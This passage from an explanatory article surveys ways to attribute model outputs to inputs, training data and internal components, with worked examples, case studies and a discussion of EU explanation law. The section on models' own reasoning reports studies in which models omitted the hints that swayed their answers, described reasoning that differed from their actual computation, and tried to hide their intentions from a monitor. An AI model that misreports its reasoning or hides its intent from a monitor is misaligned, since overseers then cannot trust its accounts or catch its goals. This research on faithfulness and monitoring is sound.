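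| Hidden units | Rule | Relevance of the hidden units | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | all contributions | 4.5 and −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | positive only | 4 and 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| x₁ and x₂ | all contributions | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | positive only | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, the unit x₁ − x₂ contributes −0.5, so it receives nothing and the full relevance of 4 goes to x₁ + x₂, which splits it between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2. The same function therefore gives different input scores depending on how a programmer wrote it. Sundararajan and colleagues counted the method among those that break implementation invariance, which is plainly right for the positive-only rule. The rule that uses all contributions avoids this problem in networks of weighted sums and ReLU units, because there it gives the same scores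 as gradient × input, which depends only on the function.

The name therefore covers two kinds of explanation, depending on the rule used. Stopping the backward pass one layer early even turns the method into component attribution, as the third column shows. Whether dependence on the implementation is a fault depends on the question. An applicant refused by two banks whose networks always agree has grounds to object if the banks give different reasons. An engineer who wants to know how this network reaches its output has less reason to object, but would learn more from the scores for the hidden units than from those for the inputs.

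### Ten examples, in training or in the prompt

Suppose the bank uses a language model to sort letters from customers into "urgent" and "can wait", and the engineers have ten correctly labelled letters. They can fine-tune the model on these letters, or leave the model unchanged and put the letters at the top of every prompt. Suppose the model sorts new letters the same way in both cases, and wrongly marks one as urgent because it resembles the third example. That example is a training example if the engineers fine-tuned the model, but part of the input if they put it in the prompt.

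The coincidence is exact for the small model. If a larger model receives examples A and B in its prompt, followed by the new input (1, 2), and predicts using the smallest weights that fit the examples, it returns 4. It returns 4.5 with A deleted from the prompt and 2 with B deleted. Retraining without each example gave the same predictions, so the influences are again −0.5 and 2, but this time without retraining.

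| | Examples in the fine-tuning set | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What they change | the parameters | the activations |
| Class of the explanation | data attribution | feature attribution |
| Cost of testing one example | another round of training | one query |
| Who can run the test | someone with the data and the training code | anyone who can edit the prompt |
| Outputs they affect | all later ones | those that follow the prompt |

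Models can learn from a prompt in much this way. In 2022, Shivam Garg and others trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on prompts full of worked examples of linear functions. The networks then predicted values of new linear functions about as well as least squares does. Johannes von Oswald and others showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Suppose ordinary training on A and B starts with both weights at 0 and minimizes half the summed squared errors. One step of size η sets the weights to η(2·A + 3·B), which predicts 11η for (1, 2). The attention layer can make the same prediction by multiplying each example's target by the dot product of that example's input with the new input, then adding the results and scaling by η to get η(2·1 + 3·3), which exists only as an activation.

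Researchers have begun to apply methods from one class to another. *TICDA* (2026) adapts Koh and Liang's influence functions to a model that reads a table of labelled examples as its context. It fits a simple regression to the model's representations of those examples, changes the weight of one example slightly and estimates the effect on the loss for a new case. An example with a high influence on itself probably has a label that the rest of the context doesn't support. The method avoids the most computationally demanding part of ordinary influence functions, the Hessian over the model's parameters. But it holds the representations fixed, so it misses any effect an example has on how the model represents the others.

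Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, score the examples in a prompt with gradients taken with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, and use the scores to choose which examples to include. On six datasets, their estimates of the model's outputs were within 1 per cent of its actual outputs. The work fits two classes because it applies a gradient method for input features to the question of which examples a model should learn from.

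The thought experiment's weak point is its assumption that behaviour stays the same. In 2022, Sewon Min and others found that giving the examples in prompts random labels barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks, whereas fine-tuning on enough random labels would teach a model to answer at random. Lukas Berglund and others found in 2023 that models fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A", though models do this easily when the sentence is in the prompt. In a controlled comparison from 2025, Andrew Lampinen and others found that models often generalised more flexibly from a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same data. Moving the ten letters could therefore change which new letters the model marks as urgent, and an explanation that held for one arrangement would need testing again for the other.

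The prompt also works only because of earlier training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that models became worse at using earlier text to predict later text when the formation of induction heads was suppressed, and better when it was sped up. The paper allows that a hidden third factor could be responsible. If the link is causal, "the third letter in the prompt caused this" is a correct input explanation, but it leaves out the training examples that enabled the model to use the letter.

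So the boundary between input and training data depends on when information reaches the model, not on what the information is. Even the timing can be unclear, as in prompt tuning, where engineers freeze a model and use gradient descent to adjust a few vectors that the model reads before the user's tokens. The vectors are learned like parameters but read like inputs, and the division provides no basis for choosing between the two descriptions. For a practical decision, the table's rows on cost and access matter more than its row on class.

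### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and readers can easily take this text as an explanation. It fits the three-way division worst of all the cases here. It may refer to anything, including a phrase in the question, a step of the model's own calculation or something the model supposedly learned in training. It contains no scores, and no outside method produces it.

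The test that worked for the other cases also fails here. Replacing the model with another that gives the same output for every input leaves the stated reasoning unchanged, so the test would class it as an explanation of the function. But the reasoning stays the same only because it is itself output. Two networks could both write "I added the units first and carried the 1" when this is true of only one network's internal computation, and a reader could not tell which one from the text.

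A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph showed one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described carrying the 1, as taught in schools.

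Other studies from 2025 tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Iván Arcuschin and others used no hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible, because a model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave out a reason. These models are now old,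 so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones.

Madsen and colleagues argued in 2026 that ordinary training rewards good answers without tying the written reasoning to the computation behind them, so any match between the two is due to chance. This seems right for reasoning that comes after the fact, but it is too strong for reasoning that the model needs. Each token the model writes becomes input for later tokens, so on a long calculation the written steps are part of the computation. Scott Emmons and others found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor when the task was too hard to do without written steps.

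A model's stated reasoning has two roles, which need different tests. It serves as working memory because the model uses it as input when generating later tokens. Investigators can test this role by deleting or altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and others did this in 2023 and found that the effect varied widely from task to task. Stated reasoning also serves as testimony, since it contains claims about inputs, components or training data. Each claim needs a test suited to whichever of these it describes.

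### Models that are interpretable by design

"Interpretable by design" describes when the explanation arises, not which factors it uses, so it can't be a fourth class. In the small model written directly as 2x₁ + x₂, the term 2x₁ is both the score of an input feature and the score of the component that holds the weight 2. The two classes merge because the designer chose components that coincide with the inputs. Other designs make other factors readable. Madsen and colleagues describe Backpack models, which attach several readable "sense vectors" to each word, and PRISM, which builds every prediction from a few learned prototypes that each represent a neighbourhood of similar training examples.

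Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, provides all three kinds of attribution for the same passage of output. It is a diffusion language model, trained to restore tokens that have been randomly replaced with a mask token. It generates text by filling in blocks of 64 masked positions.

For input attribution, Steerling uses Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This partly solves the baseline problem, because the model learned during training what a missing token looks like. But Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model at points between the mask and the real token, and training never included partially masked tokens. Replacing a token with the mask and measuring the change would avoid those points.

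For concept attribution, the designers placed a bottleneck between the main network and the final layer. It rewrites the activations as k + u + ε, where k is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that the designers fixed in advance. For each token, k includes at most 32 concepts and u at most 128. Because the final layer is linear, each output token's score splits exactly into contributions from these parts, just as the small model's 4 splits into 4.5 and −0.5.

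After instruction tuning, concepts accounted for 89 per cent of the size of these contributions, with the remainder in ε. This figure includes concepts that the model found without human labels during training, so the share that a person could readily understand is smaller. Dropping ε would have raised the figure to 100 per cent, but it hurt the model's performance too much. The exact split also covers only the last step, not how the network in front of the bottleneck decided that a concept was present. Madsen and colleagues say that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

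An exact split also did not guarantee control. At the end of pretraining, the designers tried to steer the text by adding concept directions to the activations in earlier layers. For some rarer concepts, this had no effect at any strength, and the text became less fluent. They then trained the model to respond to such changes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for the presence of the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

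The data attribution is the weakest of the three. For a passage of output, the system averages the model's internal representation and searches about 11 billion passages of training text for the nearest matches. The matches show similarity, not influence, which Madsen and colleagues considered to require too much computation to estimate at this scale. The similarity is also measured indirectly. Their definition compares passages in the model's own representation, but the index contains vectors from a different, smaller model, and a learned projection translates between the two. In a test of the compressed index, a passage taken from the index appeared among its own ten nearest matches 96.8 per cent of the time, which shows that the search works but not that the passages it finds influenced the model. By the test of function, implementation and training history, a list of similar passages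 would be the same if the model had never been trained on them, provided its parameters and the index were unchanged.

The concept module makes up only about 4 per cent of the parameters, but labelling the data for it took considerable work. The designers had a language model tag 44 million passages, reduced the tags to the concept library and trained a classifier to label the entire training set. In smaller models trained with and without the module, the module increased prediction loss, but the increase did not grow with the amount of computation.

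The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8, with scores from 48.2 to 67.3. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability lowers performance. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4. Tuning also increased the overlap between the known concepts and those the model had learned on its own, which makes it harder to tell how much of an output to attribute to a known concept.

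## Do the three kinds of method share one mathematics?

Some of the hard cases, such as *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, combine two groups on purpose. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that even the ordinary methods of each group are largely the same techniques applied to different factors. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each kind of attribution looks for a function that gives every factor a score for its effect on an output f(x). Only the factors differ.
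2. Each kind calculates the scores by perturbing factors, taking gradients or fitting a linear approximation.
3. Researchers judge all three kinds by similar tests and run into the same problems, such as heavy computation and results that vary from run to run.
4. The kinds therefore differ more in perspective than in technique.
5. Researchers should study them together, because a solution for one kind may work for another.

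### The table of techniques

The evidence for shared techniques is a table of nearly 50 methods. Here is its core, with one method per cell.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perturbation | occlusion | leave-one-out | causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Other ideas from game theory | core value | Data Banzhaf | – |
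| Mask learning | L2X | – | subnetwork pruning |
| First-order gradients | gradient × input | GradDot | attribution patching |
| Second-order gradients | Integrated Hessians | influence functions | – |
| Gradients or effects along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

Mask learning trains one mask value per factor to find a small set of factors that preserves the output. GradDot takes the dot product of the loss gradients of a training example and the new example. COAR predicts the effect of removing several components by adding up their scores.

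Some rows share a formula, while others share little beyond terminology. Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching without running the patched model. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which is gradient × input applied inside the network. LIME and datamodels also use the same procedure as each other, with different factors.

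The methods in the second-order row are much more loosely related. Both use a Hessian, but for different purposes. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives of the output to find pairs of input features that interact. Influence functions use second derivatives of the training loss to work out how far the parameters would move if a training example's weight changed, which gives only a first-order estimate of that example's effect.

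"Path" also has several meanings. Integrated Gradients follows a line from the baseline to the input, and TracIn follows the parameters through training. Both add up slopes along these paths, so in the small model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, both sets of scores add up to the full prediction of 4 for the input (1, 2). Path patching follows connections through the network and need not add up slopes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions of a path differ and describe such shared concepts as high-level ideas, not specific algorithms.

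They regard two of the three empty cells as opportunities. They consider the third, mask learning for training data, less promising because the mask would need an adjustable value for every training example and would have to be learned while the model itself was being trained. But their appendix describes a similar method from 2020, DVRL, which trains a model together with an estimator that gives each training example a probability of selection, and rewards the estimator when the model does well on separate data. However, DVRL measures how useful examples are for the model's general performance and doesn't explain individual outputs.

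### One Shapley formula, three calculations

Shapley values are a good test of the argument because every column of the table has a version of them. The formula needs only a function v(S), the output when just the factors in S are present. For the small model, we treat an absent input feature as 0 and an absent hidden unit as returning 0. We also take the prediction from an empty training set to be 0, as it would be for an untrained model with both weights at 0.

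| Factors present | Input features x₁ and x₂ | Hidden units h₁ and h₂ | Training examples A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁, h₁ or A | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only x₂, h₂ or B | 2 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Shapley values** | **2 and 2** | **4.5 and −0.5** | **0.75 and 3.25** |

For the training examples, the formula averages over the two orders in which A and B could be added. A raises the prediction from 0 to 2 if it comes first and lowers it from 4.5 to 4 if it comes second. B adds 4.5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second.

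φ_A = ½ · (2 − 0.5) = 0.75

φ_B = ½ · (4.5 + 2) = 3.25

The datamodel gave the same two scores only because there are two examples. With three or more, the Shapley value and the datamodel weight the subsets differently.

The formula is the same in all three columns, but the work needed to fill them in differs. The first two columns come from running one trained model with some of its values replaced, while the third requires training a new model for each training set.

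The effects of the training examples also don't add up. Training on A alone gives 2 and training on B alone gives 4.5, but training on both gives 4 instead of 6.5. B alone doesn't determine how its target of 3 should be divided between the two weights, so the fit splits it evenly and sets w₂ to 1.5, which is too large. Adding A fixes w₁ at 2, which lowers w₂ to 1. Input features can interact too, as they do in the network that refuses anyone with either high debt or many late payments. But in a linear model, the effects of input features and hidden units always add up, while the effects of training examples may not.

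The training column also depends on facts that the finished model doesn't contain. Suppose w₂ had started at 5 instead of 0. The model would then predict 10 with no training, 12 after training on A, 7 after training on B and 4 after training on both. The Shapley values would be −0.5 for A and −5.5 for B, even though the final model would be the same. The starting weights act much like a baseline for input features, which supports the comparison. But an analyst can choose a baseline to suit the question, while the starting weights belong to a particular training run.

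Methods that score a model's components also need a baseline. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide an attention head's importance among its three channels: the query and key, which determine which tokens the head draws information from, and the value, which determines what information it passes on. An "absent" channel carries information from a corrupted prompt instead of the original one. Three channels have only eight combinations, so the calculation is exact. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) removes combinations of larger units and reports finding parts of the 56-billion-parameter model Mixtral that specialise in particular languages.

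Researchers have had to take more drastic shortcuts for training data. KNN Shapley replaces the trained model with a simple rule that predicts from the nearest training examples. This makes the calculation fast, but the scores apply to the nearest-neighbour rule, and the original model may have used the data differently.

### Changing an input, an activation or a training set

The need to refit the model is part of a broader objection to the premise of shared techniques. "Perturbation" covers three different interventions.

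| | Input feature | Activation | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the small model | set x₂ to 0 | set h₂ to 0 | remove B |
| New prediction for (1, 2) | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| What stays the same | the whole model | the input and the parameters | the training procedure |
| What it can change | one output | one output | the outputs for all inputs |
| Typical problem | an input that would never occur | activations that no input would produce | differences due to chance in training |
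| Cost of one trial | one run of the model | one run of the model | one training run |

Setting x₂ to 0 and removing B both give 2, but only removing B changes the model. Without B, the model becomes f(x) = 2x₁, so its prediction for (0, 3) also falls, from 3 to 0. The other two kinds of explanation change too. For the input (1, 2), the feature attributions go from 2 and 2 to 2 and 0. If the hidden units stay the same and only their output weights are refitted, the component attributions go from 4.5 and −0.5 to 3 and −1. Changing the input or an activation does not affect the training data.

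Partial removal also works differently for training examples and prompt tokens. The obvious way to partially remove a training example is to multiply its gradient by a number between 0 and 1. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that there is no agreed way to partially remove a token from a prompt. They gradually mask the attention that the model pays to the token, and warn that other ways may not have the mathematical properties their method needs.

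Zhang and colleagues concede part of this objection. They say that the three kinds of method use gradients for different purposes, and that data attribution takes more computation because of retraining. They still see a common structure, and hypothesize that local function approximation, which unifies many input attribution methods, could also unify data attribution and component attribution.

The small model gives the hypothesis some support. Leave-one-out scores, influence functions and datamodels differ on A and B largely because they measure effects over different neighbourhoods of the full training set. Gradients, occlusion and LIME differ for much the same reason. TracIn doesn't fit the pattern, because it describes the actual training run instead of comparing it with runs on other data.

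So the shared structure is a function of which factors are present, and how strongly. Anyone with the model can evaluate this function with little compute when the factors are input features or components. When they are training examples, evaluating it is the main difficulty, and much of the mathematics of data attribution is designed to avoid having to do so.

### What a list of scores leaves out

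Sparse autoencoders and counterfactual explanations count against the premise that each kind of method scores factors, because a sparse autoencoder returns candidate components and a counterfactual explanation returns an altered input.

Zhang and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders learn new components instead of attributing outputs to existing ones, so they are not strictly attribution methods. But sparse autoencoders can supply the units for an attribution method, as in the sparse feature circuits that Samuel Marks and others introduced in 2024, which use gradients to find the internal features that matter for a behaviour. Counterfactual explanations come up only indirectly, in a test of whether feature attributions help people find changes that reverse a decision. Zhang and colleagues also reply more generally that the table covers most representative methods and was not meant to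 cover all of them.

This is reasonable for a table of attribution methods, but it excludes some of the hardest work on model internals. The bank's form is already divided into boxes and its records into loans, but the analyst has to choose the model's components, and the component scores depend on that choice. Dividing text into tokens or images into patches also involves a choice, though usually a less difficult one.

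A circuit also describes more than a list of scores does. Suppose two networks each have one unit for high debt and one for many late payments. The first network refuses applicants with either problem, and the second refuses only those with both. For an applicant with both problems, each unit gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in both networks. These scores are correct and complete, but they can't distinguish "either" from "both", as a description of the mechanism must. Scores for pairs of units would show the difference, and some methods in the table calculate them, but the definition of attribution requires only one score per factor.

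Researchers often build a circuit by keeping the components with the highest scores. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested such circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They scored attention heads and whole blocks of neurons on 1,000 examples per task, kept the top 10 per cent for each example, and defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples.

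Switching off the circuit for a different task harmed accuracy on a task almost as much as switching off the task's own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one of the two scoring methods and 5.4 with the other. Most of the circuits' components were blocks of neurons that mattered for every task. The circuits had nevertheless looked good by the usual standards. With the first scoring method, a typical example shared 88.6 per cent of its components with the task's circuit, and for most tasks, switching the circuit off did more harm than switching off random components of the same kinds.

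Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they covered only about 4 per cent of the neurons selected for a typical example. The models needed the parts with high scores, but those parts didn't isolate how the models performed any one task. Zhang and colleagues don't answer the objection about circuits directly, but they call component attribution a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which leaves room for work that goes beyond scores.

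### Similar tests and separate standards

The three kinds of method can largely be tested in the same way. An investigator can remove the highest-scoring factors, or keep only those, whether they are form entries, neurons or past loans. Each kind also has practical tests. Feature attribution should help people find changes that flip a decision, data attribution should find mislabelled examples, and component attribution should show which parts of a model can be removed. Zhang and colleagues add human judgement, which they call a gold standard in certain cases, but it is a weak common standard because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, human ratings can't measure faithfulness.

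The objection is that similar tests don't produce similar standards. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in research on language models. The narrow technical meaning is work that finds causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate representations, and the broad technical meaning is any study of a model's internals. The other two meanings are cultural and refer to either the work of a particular community or the whole field of interpretability.

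In the narrow technical sense, SHAP scores for a loan application are not mechanistic, however accurate they are, because they don't describe the model's internals. Probes aren't mechanistic either, because they don't establish causation. Some researchers prefer a stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Under that definition, induction heads would be only part of an explanation, because someone would still have to show how the model detects that the text is repeating.

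But the same history is also good evidence that researchers benefit from sharing work. Circuit researchers first set their work apart from saliency maps but later adopted gradient-based attribution as one of their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe how newcomers repeated old debates. Language researchers had found years earlier that badly designed probes could appear to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Recent comparisons of sparse autoencoders with partly random versions raise a very similar problem.

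Zhang and colleagues, who first called their paper *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, reply that this historical account agrees with theirs, because it describes communities with different definitions and commitments rather than strictly independent methods. Their reply only partly answers the question, since a shared gradient formula doesn't settle whether a gradient score is an explanation or a hypothesis to test by patching. The historical account also covers only two communities, both of which study language models' internals, so it is little help in deciding whether data attribution should join them.

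Another argument for separation is that each kind of method can be usefully compared with others in its own field. Data attribution can be compared with other ways of choosing a small representative training set, and component attribution with other ways of pruning a network. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within a single field. But researchers can make them and still borrow techniques across the three kinds, so the question is whether that borrowing has helped.

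### Techniques carried from one kind to another

Borrowing methods has worked best between input features and components. Attribution patching shares a known weakness of input gradients. If a component's effect on the output has levelled off, as min(x, 1) has at x = 2, the slope is 0, so attribution patching predicts no change even when replacing the activation would change the output.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the slope in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its rules treat some quantities as constants during the backward pass, such as the attention weights and the scale used to normalise activations. The paper compares both methods with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts that test whether a model can tell who received an object. For the blocks of neurons in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation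 of 0.006 with real patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956 and needed no more passes through the network than attribution patching. Relevance propagation depends on how a programmer wrote the network, but this matters much less for components, because the researcher wants to explain the implementation itself.

Researchers have also applied Integrated Gradients to components instead of inputs, where averaging slopes along a path again avoids the levelling-off problem. Jafari and colleagues found that their method produced about equally faithful circuits for subject–verb agreement in a small model, with less computation. But in Li and Subramani's tests, the two methods' component scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36, and their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical. The Integrated Gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped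 by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Explanations of individual predictions show similar disagreement.

Researchers have also begun to fill the empty cell for second-order component methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction based on the curvature of the output. Curvature measured only at the original activation would not help where a component's effect has levelled off, because the function is completely flat there. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead patches a few components exactly, uses the results to learn a correction for the fast estimates, and applies it to other components or prompts.

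Mask learning may work better for components than any of these gradient methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a score and converts the scores into mask values between 0 and 1. The lower the value, the more the method replaces the component's activation with its activation on a different input. At each training step, the method randomly chooses how many components to preserve, then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. This produces a ranking of components that works for circuits of any size.

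The method scored 5.6 on the public leaderboard of a benchmark for finding circuits, while the runner-up scored 1.95. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer the circuit retains as it grows. It has no upper limit and favours large circuits, so Arora and colleagues added a second measure that gives more weight to small ones. In their own tests on the benchmark, the method also beat gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and a version of relevance propagation.

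Their mathematical result supports the unification argument more directly. If training starts with all scores at zero and stops after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores match those of Integrated Gradients, except that some parts of the path count more than others and the scores are shifted to average zero. Two rows of the table are therefore closely related, and the gradient method is roughly a mask trained for a single step.

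*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies a single technique to all three kinds. It removes random sets of factors, fits a collection of decision trees to the resulting outputs, and uses the trees to identify which combinations matter. The factors were words, sentences or image patches in the main experiments, and training images and attention heads in two further ones. For inputs, the method predicted the effects of removal about 15 to 25 per cent better than a linear model did. For attention heads, its choice of which ones to keep was better than a linear model's and better than the best of 5,000 random choices. Its results could also be converted into Banzhaf values, which would fill another empty cell.

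Butler and colleagues looked for two kinds of interaction between training images. Redundant images have less influence together than the sum of their separate influences, as A and B do in the small model. Synergistic images have more, for instance when images from different classes jointly shape the boundary between those classes. The method found plausible cases of both. But each observation required training a model on a different subset, and the evidence was mainly examples, with no test of accuracy like those for inputs and heads.

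Researchers can also apply techniques for studying training data to inputs, where trials take much less compute. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, showed how to predict a model's output if any chosen part of its training data had been left out. The method assumes "stability", which means roughly that the higher-order effects of changing the data shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues applied the idea to prompts to estimate how the probability of a response would change if each token were removed in turn.

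Testing n tokens directly takes n runs of the model. Under the stability assumption, the new method estimates all n effects to within an error proportional to ε with a number of evaluations proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, however long the prompt is. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also calculates higher derivatives in random directions. Backpropagation gives the slopes for all the tokens at once, so the method needs fewer evaluations than a direct copy of Gunn's would. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. In their test on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, the effects shrank as the stability assumption requires, but larger models and longer prompts would be a harder test of that assumption.

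## What each kind has achieved in use

The three-way division could help people choose a method if their questions fall into the same three groups. People affected by a decision, developers, rights holders and regulators often want an explanation of a model.

A refused borrower may want to know whether the bank used a wrong figure, or what would change the result. Explanations by input suit both questions. An explanation of one refusal is not enough for a borrower who suspects discrimination, because someone has to compare many applicants. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, sets the practical standard that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which a faithful list of scores could easily fail to do.

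Developers usually want to repair a fault, and the repair they plan often determines the kind of explanation they need. To delete bad training records or switch off part of a network, they must first know which records or which part caused the fault.

A newspaper may want to know whether its articles were used to train a language model and whether a particular answer depended on them. The developer could settle the first question by disclosing its sources, while data attribution methods address the second. A regulator may need any of the three kinds of explanation, since it has to check single decisions as well as whole systems.

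### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions based on AI systems. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, here the bank, must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a loan officer made the final decision based on the score.

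The article doesn't specify what should explain the decision. "Main elements of the decision" most naturally means the important entries on the form and the bank's cut-off, rather than the network's neurons or 50,000 past loans. A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, supports this reading. A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

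The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear, because the right to an explanation formally applies already but the definition of high-risk systems it relies on does not yet apply. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that date and Article 86 unchanged but postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Those sections now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and the law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected.

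The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that introduced its network in 2026 and did not significantly change its design might therefore never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86, though a court could interpret the text differently.

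A separate, older duty covers training content. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The amendment did not change this article either. Formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The summary may help a newspaper find out whether its articles were in the data, but providers do not have to link any output to a source, so the law gives rights holders no claim to data attribution. Article 53 also doesn't apply to a network that only scores loans.

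The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. The power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The law doesn't limit these orders to one kind of explanation, so the Office could ask about inputs, internals or training data.

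### What researchers study and what people use

People who apply explanations mostly use a different kind of method from the one researchers publish most about. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted conference papers and surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project.

| Topic or method | Share of 617 papers | Share of 34 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanations | 31% | 29.4% |
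| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 11.8% |
| Feature attribution | 18% | 70.6% |
| Data attribution | 2% | 8.8% |

The columns are only roughly comparable because a paper or respondent could fall under several headings. For example, "concept-based" includes sparse autoencoders, so many of those papers probably also counted as mechanistic interpretability. But the gap for feature attribution is too large to be the result of labelling.

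The paper count has several weaknesses. The researchers checked too few of the language model's classifications by hand to test a share as small as 2 per cent. They also began by searching abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". Papers on training data often use other terms, such as "influence" or "data valuation", so their true share may be higher. The mix also varied between conferences, with mechanistic interpretability making up 8 per cent of the relevant papers at ICML 2023 and 30 per cent at ICLR 2025.

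The survey of users is even weaker evidence about industry, because only 6 of its 34 respondents worked in industry, while 24 worked in academia. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, each named by 20 respondents, followed by debugging, named by 18. Only three named compliance with regulations.

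Knowing the right group of methods was not enough to choose one. The respondents who used feature attribution named 16 techniques, and eight of the 34 said they had not known which method to choose. Speith's proposed decision tree might have helped them, but most people seem to have chosen for simpler reasons. Eighteen picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it.

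Most respondents (26) said the method had helped them significantly or moderately. But 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not checked whether theirs was correct. Five of those eight assumed it was correct because it matched their expectations. Plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness, so these reports of success are hard to interpret.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should spend less effort on new methods, which 77 per cent of the papers proposed, and more on defining what explanations are for. They answer the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning, by arguing that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of its predictions, while explainability has nothing similar. This seems right about most of the field, though a few researchers have tried to supply such a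 measure by building a fault into a model and testing whether an explanation reveals it.

### A known fault and all three kinds of method

In a rare comparison, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested all three kinds of method on the same problem. They trained image models to rely on an artificial signal, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and then applied feature attribution, concept scores and rankings of training examples. None of these reliably exposed the signal to a user who didn't already know what to look for, and the methods did especially badly on signals that are hard to see, such as the blur. Feature attribution also suggested that models relied on a signal they did not use.

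A refused borrower who suspects that postcode affected the score can still test that suspicion directly. A developer who has no suspicion yet is in a harder position, which the later comparisons address.

### The auditing game

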